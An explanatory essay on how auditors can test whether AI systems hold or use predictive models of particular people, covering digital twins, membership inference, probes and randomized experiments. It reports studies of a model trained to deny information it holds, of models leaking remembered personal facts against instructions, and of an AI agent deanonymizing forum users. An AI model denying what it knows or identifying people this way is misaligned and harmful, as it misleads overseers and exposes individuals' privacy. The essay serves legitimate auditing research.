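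Twins' predictions can also distinguish people better without getting any closer to their actual answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full-record predictions show which person feels less in control. The correlation between twins' and people's answers on each question reflects this difference, and it was higher with the full record (0.197) than with demographics (0.145).

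That is still a small improvement. If answers followed a bell curve, a correlation of r would give −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits per answer, or about 0.029 bits for the full record and 0.015 for demographics. An auditor would need roughly 450 answers from one person for the extra 0.013 bits per answer to add up to odds of 64 to 1.

### Why the gain varies so much

The measures do not fully explain the difference in results, because Park and colleagues found a clear gain on exact matches too. Their newer model is probably not the main reason, since Peng and colleagues did no better with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro than with GPT-4.1. A likelier reason is that an interview about someone's life and opinions bears directly on a survey of attitudes, while 500 answers about personality and spending may not help much in predicting what someone does in an unfamiliar task.

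*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) provides evidence that a language model's predictions can contain information about particular people even when they are less accurate overall than the average answer. The paper splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In four public data sets, predicting the average for everybody was more accurate than the model's individual predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. However, the model's predictions explained 4.44 percent of the variation in the deviations. That share fell to less than 0.04 percent when the team matched each participant with predictions made for somebody else. A provider would therefore be wrong to cite lower accuracy than the average as evidence that its system has no person models.

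Swapping predictions between people is a useful test because it leaves every group result unchanged. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* about digital twins that reproduce the average effects of psychology experiments. Such twins may contain very little information about which individuals differ from the average, so neither success nor failure at the group level is evidence about whether a system models particular people.

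Ahn and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in people's deviations could be predicted, using a data set in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61 percent of the variation was stable, and the rest was unpredictable noise. Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro, rather than due to a general habit of giving high or low answers. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, whereas the person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent. The twins also did far better on questions about support for policies than on other questions, although people's answers to both were about equally stable.

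This matters for Pell because her letters record how she responded to three similar job offers, which makes them more like past answers to the same question than a personality profile. A system that predicts Pell poorly in general might still predict her next job decision quite well, and an auditor who tested it on her tastes in music would not discover this.

A provider may also be able to predict people more accurately from the same records than a language model does by itself. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple ridge regression to the records behind the twins and to other participants' answers to the question being predicted. It explained 9 percent of the variation in deviations in one data set and 15 percent in another, against 4 and 5 percent for the language model. The comparison is not quite fair, since the language model saw nobody's answers to that question, but a housing authority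 would have thousands of past decisions by other residents and could use them in the same way. Park and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned a fairly small open model on other participants' interviews and answers. The fine-tuned model reached 75.2 percent on the survey, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 5.5.

Ordinary records can be enough for an AI to predict particular people. Kinzinger and Hartmann made twins of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years and resembles the mixed data that companies collect about customers. On 183 questions that the twins had not seen, the best correlation across people was 0.590, about three times the figure from Peng and colleagues, and it rose as the twins received more information. The panel covers topics such as work, family and household equipment, and a person's other answers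 probably reveal more about these than about a new psychological task.

More information about a person does not always improve predictions, though. *HugAgent* (2025) tests whether language models can infer people's current opinions on healthcare, surveillance and housing from interviews, and then predict how those opinions would change under new conditions. 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives the results for 54 participants. The best model was correct 77.6 percent of the time on current opinions but only 68.6 percent on new situations, where participants' own answers two weeks later matched their earlier ones 85.7 percent of the time. An interview raised GPT-4o's score on new situations from 39.8 to 63.1 percent, but additional rounds of interview lowered the score of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 61.8 to 59.0 percent. On healthcare, GPT-4o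 usually predicted the direction of a change in opinion correctly, but it was right about whether an opinion would change at all only 49 percent of the time.

This is some comfort to the residents, because an operator who wants to tailor an offer needs to know how a person will react to conditions that are new to her. But an interview still improved the predictions a great deal.

Casual writing seems to be less useful than interviews for predicting a person. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. Predictions from the posts were not consistently better than guesses from general population tendencies, and longer collections of posts did not reliably reduce the errors. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old by now,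 so a current system might make better predictions from the same posts.

The gain also differs between people. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center test of AI survey respondents, found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. An average over all residents could therefore hide a group that the system predicts well.

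### Why lives are hard to predict

Predicting how someone's life will turn out years later is harder than predicting a survey answer. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families. They had thousands of facts about each child, collected between birth and the age of nine. The usual measure in such work is

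R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of predicting the average for everyone),

so 0 is no better than the average and 1 is perfect. The best entry for school grades reached 0.19, and the winning models only modestly outperformed a regression on four variables that an expert had chosen.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, tested whether the six outcomes were an unlucky selection by using the same survey to predict 484. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Compared with a model that used a single variable, their elaborate procedure improved R² by a median of only 0.01.

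A few outcomes were much more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes tend to change slowly or follow a regular pattern. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted as well as the winning model.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, looked for the reasons by interviewing 40 families from the survey, many of them families whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best algorithm predicted. They divide the expected error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X the information that the system has about a person and f(X) its prediction, then

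E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The variance term is the irreducible error, which arises because people with identical records still have different outcomes. The other term is the learning error, which arises because the system has not learned the correct average outcome for people with that record.

Learning error falls as the system gets more cases or better methods. It was bound to be large in the Challenge, which had 12,942 variables and only 2,121 families to learn from. Collecting more variables can increase this error, because there are then more possible combinations and fewer examples of each. A stronger system with data on millions of people could remove much of it. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and a few thousand families at most, so their results do not show what such a system could do.

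Irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of records. One girl in the study, whom the researchers call Hennessey, said in the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview she described fights, and said that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 2.71 out of 4, and she got 1.25. A system with access to her messages might have detected how her home differed from those of other children who gave the same answer. Another girl, Lola, beat her prediction with a 3.75, possibly because a neighbor and grandparents looked after her, which the survey had not recorded. A system that reads a family's correspondence could detect that kind of help too.

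Other events happened after data collection ended. Bella was doing well at nine, but then her father died and she eventually dropped out of school. Charles got poor grades in the one term that counted because he had moved his online lessons to the basement, where he played video games. A more capable system with the same childhood data could at best have given a probability for these events. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related limit in chaotic systems, where tiny measurement errors grow over time, so short-term prediction may be feasible while long-term prediction is impossible.

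These limits apply less to predictions about Pell than to predictions of a nine-year-old's future grades. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods, such as a day, and where a person's past behavior is a good guide to the same behavior later. Predicting whether Pell will accept an offer next week meets both conditions fairly well. The housing system also controls some events that an outside forecaster would have to guess, including which offer she gets and when.

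### Forecasts without a stored profile

In most of the twin experiments, the personal information was in the model's context, not its weights. Park and colleagues had recorded new interviews, and Claude Opus 5.5 could use a transcript without any training on that participant. The improvement from 60.4 to 69.4 percent therefore came from text the model received while running. A system can improve this much even when the claim that it stores no model of the person is true.

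Conversely, the weights may hold a fact that no training document states. In an experiment reported in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave five real cities invented names such as City 50337. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each city, giving its distance or direction from a well-known place, such as "City 50337 is 16,900 kilometers from Sydney." To keep the task from being trivial, they used only places at least 2,000 kilometers away and added small errors to the distances. No statement revealed which city it was. Afterwards the models could often say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning first.

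To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers checked how often a model gave the same answer for the other invented names. It consistently gave that answer more often for the correct name. They also put up to 200 of the statements into the context of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which essentially failed. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably inferred the location during training rather than when asked. In another task, models that had seen only the results of single coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased.

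Suppose a provider deletes every document that names Pell but keeps her colleagues' letters about "the night nurse on the third floor". As with the city in the experiment, training might combine these letters into one description, and a model with a staff list showing who worked nights could connect it to her. The experiment doesn't show that this happens often. It used thousands of statements about each of five famous cities, whereas Pell's colleagues may have mentioned her a dozen times. The models were also unreliable on more complicated patterns. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both, so GPT-3.5's weakness is not a safe basis for claiming that a system stores no model of a person. Searching the training data for the person's name is not enough to support that claim either.

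Similarly, removing names from the material that a running system receives may not stop it from identifying people. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a language model summarize each user's posts, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer in the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

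For larger tests, the team replaced the agent with a fixed procedure. A language model extracts clues from a person's posts, such as interests, career details and writing habits. The procedure turns these clues into a list of numbers and finds the candidates whose lists are most similar. A model then compares the likeliest candidates in detail and assigns a confidence score, and the procedure makes no identification if the score is below a chosen threshold. When the team required 99 percent of identifications to be correct, this method matched 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, while an older method based on structured data matched 0.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from the detailed comparison, since similarity search alone matched 4.4 percent.

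These rates would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because everyone in the Hacker News tests had published a link to their real name. On a harder task, matching Reddit users' accounts across different film forums, the method found only 2.8 percent of matches at the same precision. The team also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify 9 correctly, though the team had to judge this by hand.

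A system that identifies someone can then look up whatever else is on record about her and use it to forecast what she will do. If Pell sends the housing office an unsigned complaint, a system with a search tool might work out that she wrote it, retrieve her old newspaper columns and predict how she will respond to an offer. It could do this even though neither the complaint nor the request it was given named her.

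A system does not have to work out who is involved when it forecasts what public figures will do. A forecast of whether a prime minister will resign or a judge will retire is already about a particular person, and a system can make one from the day's news. A provider that allows questions about public events therefore cannot truthfully promise that its system never forecasts identified people.

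## Tests that question the system from outside

An auditor with black-box access has to look for person models in the system's output, and the easiest first test is to ask about a particular person, such as Ruth Pell. If the system replies that it has no information about her, that may be true. But a system trained on her newspaper columns might give the same reply, either because its developers trained it to decline questions about private people or because it has learned to deny having information that it holds.

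### Asking the system

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built a model whose denials they knew to be false. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on 500 first-person questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a woman. A second version was trained on answers that suited a man. Nothing in the training text stated the user's gender, and further examples taught the model to deny having any information about it. On new questions with one right answer for women and another for men, the model did about as well as an ordinary Gemma whose prompt gave the user's gender. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no such information.

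A reply like that contains no clue to the gender, so an auditor with no other evidence must guess. The team got around this either by starting the model's answer themselves, for example with "My secret is:", and letting the model continue, or by having it write the user's next message instead of its own. With these methods, a second language model acting as the auditor identified the gender more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

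Drawing out hidden knowledge this way refutes a system's denial, but failing to draw any out doesn't confirm it. The same methods largely failed on another model, which the team had trained to hide a single word. In the successful test, the auditor also knew that the secret was the user's gender and had only two answers to choose from, whereas an auditor asking about Pell doesn't know which facts to look for. Cywiński and colleagues add that a model that acquires information over a long and complicated training process may spread it more widely through its weights, which could make it harder to draw out.

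Detailed answers are not reliable evidence either, because models often invent details about people. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked 143,616 claims the models made about the users. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent of the claims lacked adequate support in the three facts. A human checked 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude 95 percent of the time on whether a claim was acceptable.

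The models also reviewed their own claims, and some did it very badly. Qwen3-8B marked 13 percent of its claims as unsupported, compared with Claude's figure of 49 percent. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, with a rank correlation of −0.60, although with only 12 models the true correlation could be about zero. Self-review was more useful for comparing claims from the same model. Given one supported and one unsupported claim, a model's own ratings ranked them correctly 58 to 83 percent of the time. An auditor could therefore use a system's self-ratings to decide which of its claims to check first, but shouldn't rely on them to judge which of two systems invents less.

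An invented profile of Pell is not a person model, but a system that used it to forecast her choices would still break a no-use promise. Invented details can also accumulate. In a pilot with two users, nine of the 12 models kept adding inferred attributes to their notes at a steady rate, though the prompt included an instruction to preserve earlier entries.

Asking a model whether it recognizes a name can give misleading results. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three current models whether they recognized the names of 995 public figures, along with made-up names that belonged to nobody well known. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered "yes" for 98.5 percent of the public figures, but also for 14.5 percent of the made-up names. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "yes" for 19.9 percent of the made-up names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 5.1 percent. If Luna is as likely to answer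 "yes" for Pell when it has no information about her as it is for a made-up name, then a "yes" is at most about seven times as likely when it has information about her as when it has none.

### Ranking true facts above false ones

An auditor can avoid relying on a model's statements about itself by measuring which facts about a person it treats as probable. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, developed a method for this called WikiMem. It takes a fact such as "Ruth Pell's occupation is nurse", replaces "nurse" with 100 false values such as "carpenter", and calculates how surprising the model finds each version. The surprise is

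NLL = −Σ log p(word | the words before it),

so a sentence that the model considers likely has a low value.

Raw surprise would favor common occupations and occupations that suit the sound of a name. WikiMem therefore repeats the calculation with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Ruht Plel", and scores each value v by

score(v) = average NLL(scrambled names, v) − NLL(real name, v).

Staufer's full formula also compares the name with "this person", but that term cancels out at the weighting used in the experiments. Suppose the model gives "teacher" a probability of 10 percent after Pell's real name and 9 percent after the scrambled ones, and "nurse" 8 percent and 2 percent. "Teacher" scores log(10/9), or about 0.1, and "nurse" scores log(8/2), or about 1.4. "Nurse" ranks higher even though "teacher" is more probable, because Pell's name raises the probability of "nurse" much more. WikiMem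 repeats the ranking with ten paraphrases, since a small change in wording can change the result. It treats the fact as memorized when the true value ranks first.

The WikiMem data set has more than 5,000 sentence templates for 243 properties from the public database Wikidata, such as occupation and blood type. Staufer tested 15 open models on 200 people, half with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. The test used only five properties: occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship. Every model memorized more about the well-known people. For Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B, the memorization rates were 38.8 percent for the well-known group and 22.4 percent for the less-known group.

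Memorization also increased with model size, but not steadily. Among the lesser-known people, the rate was 4.4 percent for the smallest model, Pythia-410M, and 18.7 percent for LLaMA 3.1-70B, less than for LLaMA's much smaller 8B version. The margin by which memorized facts beat the false ones did keep rising with model size.

These rates depend heavily on the scoring rule, which penalizes a fact that ranks first in some wordings but not in others. If one successful wording is enough, LLaMA 3.1-8B counts as having memorized more than 80 percent of the facts about well-known people. But a lenient rule also counts more lucky guesses. A model that ranked the 101 values at random would put the true value first about 1 percent of the time with one wording, and at least once in 11 independent wordings about 10 percent of the time.

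Most chat services don't show users the probability the model assigns to a sentence they supply. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted the method to such services by building LMP2, a tool that lets people check their own names. The user enters a name and a true fact. LMP2 then sends the model unfinished sentences, some ending in the first two letters of the true answer and others in random pairs of letters. The model completes the last word of each. If the completions keep converging on one answer, the tool reports a strong association.

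In a study with 303 residents of the European Union, GPT-4o got 11 of 50 features right at least 60 percent of the time. Its accuracy was about 94 percent for gender, 77 percent for native language and 72 percent for eye color. It did badly on facts that vary more from person to person, getting the occupation right for 2 of 30 people and the date of birth for 2 of 44. Answers were more accurate for participants who thought their name revealed their national background (50 percent) than for those who thought it didn't (28 percent). Anyone who knew the name could achieve much of this accuracy by guessing from the population baseline.

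Staufer and Morehouse doubt that guessing explains everything, since GPT-4o also did fairly well on less common traits such as blue eyes. The prompts may account for some of this. The random letter pairs always included a vowel, so a prompt ending in "bl" could come only from a participant's own answer, and "bl" strongly suggests "blue". The tool compares each result with one for a generic person, which should correct for part of the problem. Accuracy was also about twice as high for facts that participants had seen or put online, but gender, the feature participants tested most often, is both often online and easy to guess from a name.

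In their follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) accept that a correct output does not show where the information came from. The model may have memorized a record, combined scattered clues, inferred the fact from the name or relied on what is common in the population. Rare facts are more informative. A guess at a full date of birth has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right, so a correct date provides about 15 bits of evidence that the model has information specific to that person. A correct gender provides at most about one bit.

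A low score is much weaker evidence about a private person than a high one. Staufer's lesser-known people all had Wikidata entries, and Pell doesn't. Even for well-known people, LLaMA 3.1-8B's rate was below 40 percent on facts as basic as occupation and citizenship, so the test often fails where a model very probably has the information. Questions about "Ruth Pell" can also miss what the model learned if its training data describe her only as "the night nurse on the third floor". The auditor can add details to specify which Ruth Pell she means, but extra facts about the person consistently lowered the scores in Staufer's experiments.

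The result also depends on which facts are tested. In a separate survey of 155 people, respondents said they would be most concerned if a language model produced their phone number, place of residence or medical condition, whether accurate or invented. But of the 303 people who used LMP2, only 4 tested their phone number and only 9 a medical condition. A model that fails on all 50 features could still contain the fact that Pell accepts jobs and withdraws in the last week, which none of the features covers.

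### Looking for training records

In membership inference, the auditor tests whether the provider trained the model on a particular document, such as one of Pell's letters. Training reduces a model's error in predicting the texts it was trained on, so in the simplest test, the auditor measures the model's error on the letter and classifies the letter as training data if the error is below a threshold. Newer tests also account for some texts being easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them.

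A low error is convincing only if it would be rare in a model that had never trained on the letter. The auditor therefore needs the false positive rate,

FPR = Pr[the test says "used" | the model trained without the letter].

In a laboratory, researchers can train many small models without a particular letter and measure how often a test wrongly reports that the letter was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders can't measure this error rate for a large commercial model, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and training new models for comparison would cost far too much.

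Many researchers have instead run the test on texts that the model cannot have seen, such as those written after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues object that such texts also differ in other ways. Newer texts mention later events, for example, so the test may be detecting their date. An error rate averaged over other texts may also be wrong for this particular letter. Suppose that, through chance variation in training, half of all models trained without the letter would still predict it well, but none would predict the newer texts well. The test would then wrongly flag the letter half the time, but the check on newer texts would find no errors.

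Comparing a published column with Pell's unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem, because other people quote and discuss the column once it is out. A model trained on their texts can predict the column better than it predicts the drafts, even if it never processed the column itself. This is a serious objection if Pell wants to prove that the provider copied her work. It matters less for the claim that no model of her is stored, because the quotations also contain information about her.

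Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a similar problem in tests on image classifiers. The tests often flagged images that closely resembled training images but that the models had not trained on. False positives were up to several thousand times as common among these images as in the data set as a whole. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests are better at detecting a memorized group of similar records than an exact record. This may help an auditor who is looking for a particular person, since each such group in a face recognition system is likely to be one person.

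Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of test that do give reliable positive results. One uses canaries, random strings that an author puts into a text before publishing it. If Pell adds a random nine-digit number to a column, every other number was equally likely, so a model that did not train on the column has no reason to prefer hers. The auditor ranks her number among a set X of possible numbers by the model's error and reports a hit if it is among the best k. The false positive rate is then at most

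FPR ≤ k / |X|.

If her number comes first among 10,000 candidates, the probability of that happening by chance was at most 1 in 10,000. Watermarks, hidden patterns that an author adds to a text, allow a similar calculation. The remaining test is extraction. If the model reproduces a long passage of Pell's letter word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

Canaries and watermarks help only people who added them before publishing. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* that many existing texts already contain random strings, such as shortened web links, cryptocurrency addresses and the codes that software uses to identify files. An auditor can generate any number of alternatives in the same format and rank the real string against them. On open models with known training data, the method identified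 which collections of text the developers had used, without false positives. If one of Pell's old columns contains a shortened link, an auditor could test that link the same way, but a hit would be evidence that the model was trained on the column only if the link appeared nowhere else.

These methods make positive results more trustworthy, but a provider can't use a negative result as proof that a letter was not in the training data. Rossi and colleagues cite work by Maini and colleagues in which most membership tests did no better than guessing when the comparison texts came from the same source as the training texts. Suppose a test flags 6 percent of the texts that a model trained on and 5 percent of those it didn't. If an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model trained on Pell's letter, a negative result should lower her estimate only to 49.7 percent.

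A negative canary test has the same weakness, because a model may learn what a column reveals about Pell without retaining a nine-digit number it encountered once.

### Changing the person and nothing else

A randomized experiment tests whether information about a person changes what the system does, so it bears most directly on the no-use claim. In the best-known model for such experiments, a 2004 study of the job market, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés with racially suggestive names and got substantially different numbers of replies depending on the name. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, but *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute. Replacing "Ruth Pell" with another name may also change the applicant's apparent age, ethnicity or class, so a different answer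 does not necessarily come from a person model.

Wang and Song dealt with this by giving each of their public figures up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the real name by a single edit, and an unrelated made-up name of the same region and gender. They inserted each name into the same short text and asked the models to record the person's occupation, age group and country, using only what the text said or clearly implied. When the text gave no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the famous person's real one 17 percent of the time. For example, it recorded that Sheryl Crow worked in entertainment, although the text said only that she liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. It never did this with the made-up names or with those that shared only a first name or surname, so the effect came from information about the individual.

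The other two models left the occupation blank every time, even though they recognized more than 90 percent of the public figures. An experiment can therefore find that a system doesn't use personal information it has. That result may also apply to only one kind of output. Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in a remembered occupation, but when Wang and Song asked it to rate job applicants' leadership potential from a note about their hobbies, a famous name raised the average score from 1.08 to 1.36 out of 10.

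The result also depends on the rest of the text and on the instructions. When the text gave an occupation that contradicted the famous person's real one, none of the models ever used the remembered occupation. An auditor who tested the housing system only with complete application files might therefore miss an effect that appears when a file has gaps. When Wang and Song promised Luna a bonus for every specific answer, it supplied the remembered occupation 29 percent of the time instead of 17, so an auditor should test with the same instructions the system uses in service.

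For a private person like Pell, changing the records is usually more informative than changing the name. Tschantz and colleagues showed that interference in a computer system is the same as a causal effect of the restricted inputs on the visible outputs. An auditor can therefore test for it with a randomized experiment, as in a drug trial. She starts with comparable test accounts, randomly chooses which ones get the restricted information, treats them identically otherwise and compares the results.

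Suppose she opens eight accounts with the same age, job and income and adds copies of Pell's letters to four of them, chosen at random. Over a month, the accounts with the letters receive 9, 8, 8 and 7 offers of housing in other towns, and those without receive 5, 4, 4 and 3. If the letters had no effect, each account would have received the same number of offers whichever group it was in. The auditor can therefore work out what every other random choice of four accounts would have given. There are

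8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways to choose them, and only the actual choice gives the treated group as many as 32 offers. The probability of such an extreme result by chance is 1/70, or about 1.4 percent. If she would have been equally interested in a difference in the other direction, it is 2/70.

This is a permutation test. It suits an unfamiliar system because it requires no assumptions about how the system works or how its outputs vary, only that the assignment was random and that the accounts didn't affect one another. It doesn't show where in the system the effect arises. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of Google passing information to an advertiser, which then changes the advertisements it submits. The housing system might likewise pass Pell's letters to a contractor that ranks the offers. Where the effect arises probably makes little difference to Pell, but it matters to an auditor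 who has to decide whether the provider or the contractor broke the promise.

### What a null result is worth

If the two groups of accounts receive similar offers, the auditor has learned little, because an experiment with eight accounts can easily miss an effect. Suppose the letters move a treated account above all the untreated ones half the time and otherwise do nothing. All four treated accounts would then rank above all the untreated ones in only about 15 percent of experiments. No black-box test can prove that the letters never matter, so the auditor needs enough trials to put a useful upper limit on how often they do.

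If each trial has probability p of revealing a person model or its use, which counts as a hit, then the chance of no hits in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 questions and no hits, the highest rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The auditor can then say with 95 percent confidence that the hit rate is below about 1 percent. A convenient approximation is 3/n.

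This limit holds only if the questions are independent. Thirty questions in ten wordings each make 300 prompts, but if the wordings of a question always succeed or fail together, they count as only 30 trials and the limit rises to about 10 percent. The auditor must also allow for questions that fail to reveal information the system has. If a question exposes an existing person model only one time in five, 300 independent questions that expose nothing limit the underlying rate to about 5 percent, not 1. Nobody has measured that sensitivity for ordinary private people, because doing so would require a set of people whom the system is known to have modeled.

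Even a limit of 1 percent may not be reassuring. If the system makes 200 decisions about Pell over her lifetime and uses a forecast in 1 percent of them, there is an 87 percent chance that it does so at least once. If the 300 trials instead test 300 randomly chosen residents once each, the result still allows for nearly 50,000 modeled people in a country of five million.

The limit also applies only to the kind of question the auditor sampled. If she drew her 300 questions at random from the decisions the system makes, the result applies to those decisions. Three hundred questions about facts such as Pell's birthplace and eye color put no limit on how often the system can predict whether Pell will take a job.

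## Reading a model's internal states

An auditor with white-box access can search the model's internal states, which are lists of numbers, for information about Ruth Pell, even if the system has not revealed any in its answers. Researchers developed most of the methods for doing this to understand neural networks in general, and later used them to find out what a chatbot infers about its user. Those inferences usually place the user in a group, such as an age or income bracket, so an auditor has to adapt the methods to find a person model.

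### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's internal states. To train a probe for gender, a researcher collects a few thousand conversations with users whose gender she knows, runs each one through the model and saves the internal state h at a chosen layer. The simplest probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

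p(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b until its probabilities fit the known answers. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on conversations she held back from training. Real states have thousands of numbers, but if a state had only two, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe had learned the weights 2 and −1 with b = −1, the total would be 1.5 and the probability of "female" about 82 percent. The model does not change while the probe is trained and tested, so any information the probe finds must already be in the state.

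In a 2024 study, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They used conversations in which language models played users with a given attribute. The probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time when a prompt first asked the model about the user, and 91 to 96 percent of the time when they read the model's internal state at the end of the user's message. The team also built a dashboard that showed users what the model had inferred about them and let them change it.

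Such accuracy suggests that the model forms a description of its user. But Viegas (2024), a member of the team, asked in a talk whether the probes had found "a world model or a word model". When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies her as wealthy. The model may have inferred that she is rich, or its state may only reflect a word in her message that often appears near talk of money.

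Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how far words alone could explain the result. Garg trained an ordinary classifier on the same conversations, giving it only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. This classifier used no language model, so its accuracy is a floor that a probe has to beat before it can show that the model adds anything. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows. Garg's measure is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

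share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg had no way to estimate the ceiling for user attributes and set it to 1.

| Attribute | Probe on internal states | Classifier on the text alone | Share of the gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

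The shares, calculated from unrounded scores, mean little here because the floor is so high that the gap is only 0.02 to 0.08. Comparing the scores directly is more informative. All four probe scores lie within the text classifier's margin of error, and the probes that read the end of the user's message scored below the classifier on every attribute. The classifier needed only the user's side of the conversation to do this well. When Garg trained it on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned the style of the model that played the user.

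Garg concludes that the published accuracies do not show whether there is a user model. The models playing the users wrote their messages to reveal the attribute, so a probe could score highly whether or not a user model exists. A better test would need conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away.

Some other probing results are more convincing. One earlier study had trained probes to predict dates associated with historical figures from the internal states of two Llama-2 models as they processed the figures' names. Spelling alone predicted these dates with an R² of 0.60, since some names belong to particular periods. The larger model's internal states gave 0.83, which closes 58 percent of the gap between spelling and perfect prediction. These states therefore contained information about individuals that could not easily be inferred from the spelling of their names. For locations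 within New York City, however, spelling gave 0.33 and the larger model's states only 0.36, so the probe offered no good evidence that the model had a map of the city.

A population baseline is the natural minimum comparison for an auditor looking for person models. Suppose she wants to know whether the housing system's internal states contain forecasts of who will accept a job in another town. She could train a probe on the states and a classifier on age, occupation and income, then compare them on residents whose decisions she knows. If the system has the residents' letters in its context, she also needs a classifier trained on the letters, because the probe might be computing the forecast from facts that the system merely copied.

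The auditor would need data on thousands of residents to train the probe. Pell's three job offers are far too few, so the auditor would have to train it on other people and then apply it to Pell. The probe could reveal a forecast that the system routinely makes about everybody, but it would probably miss a fact that the system has only about Pell.

### Extracting a user model

A probe can detect only what its training labels define. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, have tried to overcome this limit with decoders, models that take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them in words. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract what a model had inferred about its user. They were concerned, for example, that an assistant might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce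 the user's unfounded fears. Their decoder outperformed asking the model directly and also worked in new contexts. It predicted how the model would behave after the researchers edited the model's internal states, which is some evidence that the decoder was reading information the model uses.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds a bottleneck, in which one network turns the model's internal states into a short list of concepts and a decoder answers questions about the model's behavior using only that list. An auditor can inspect the list, which makes it easier to see what an answer is based on.

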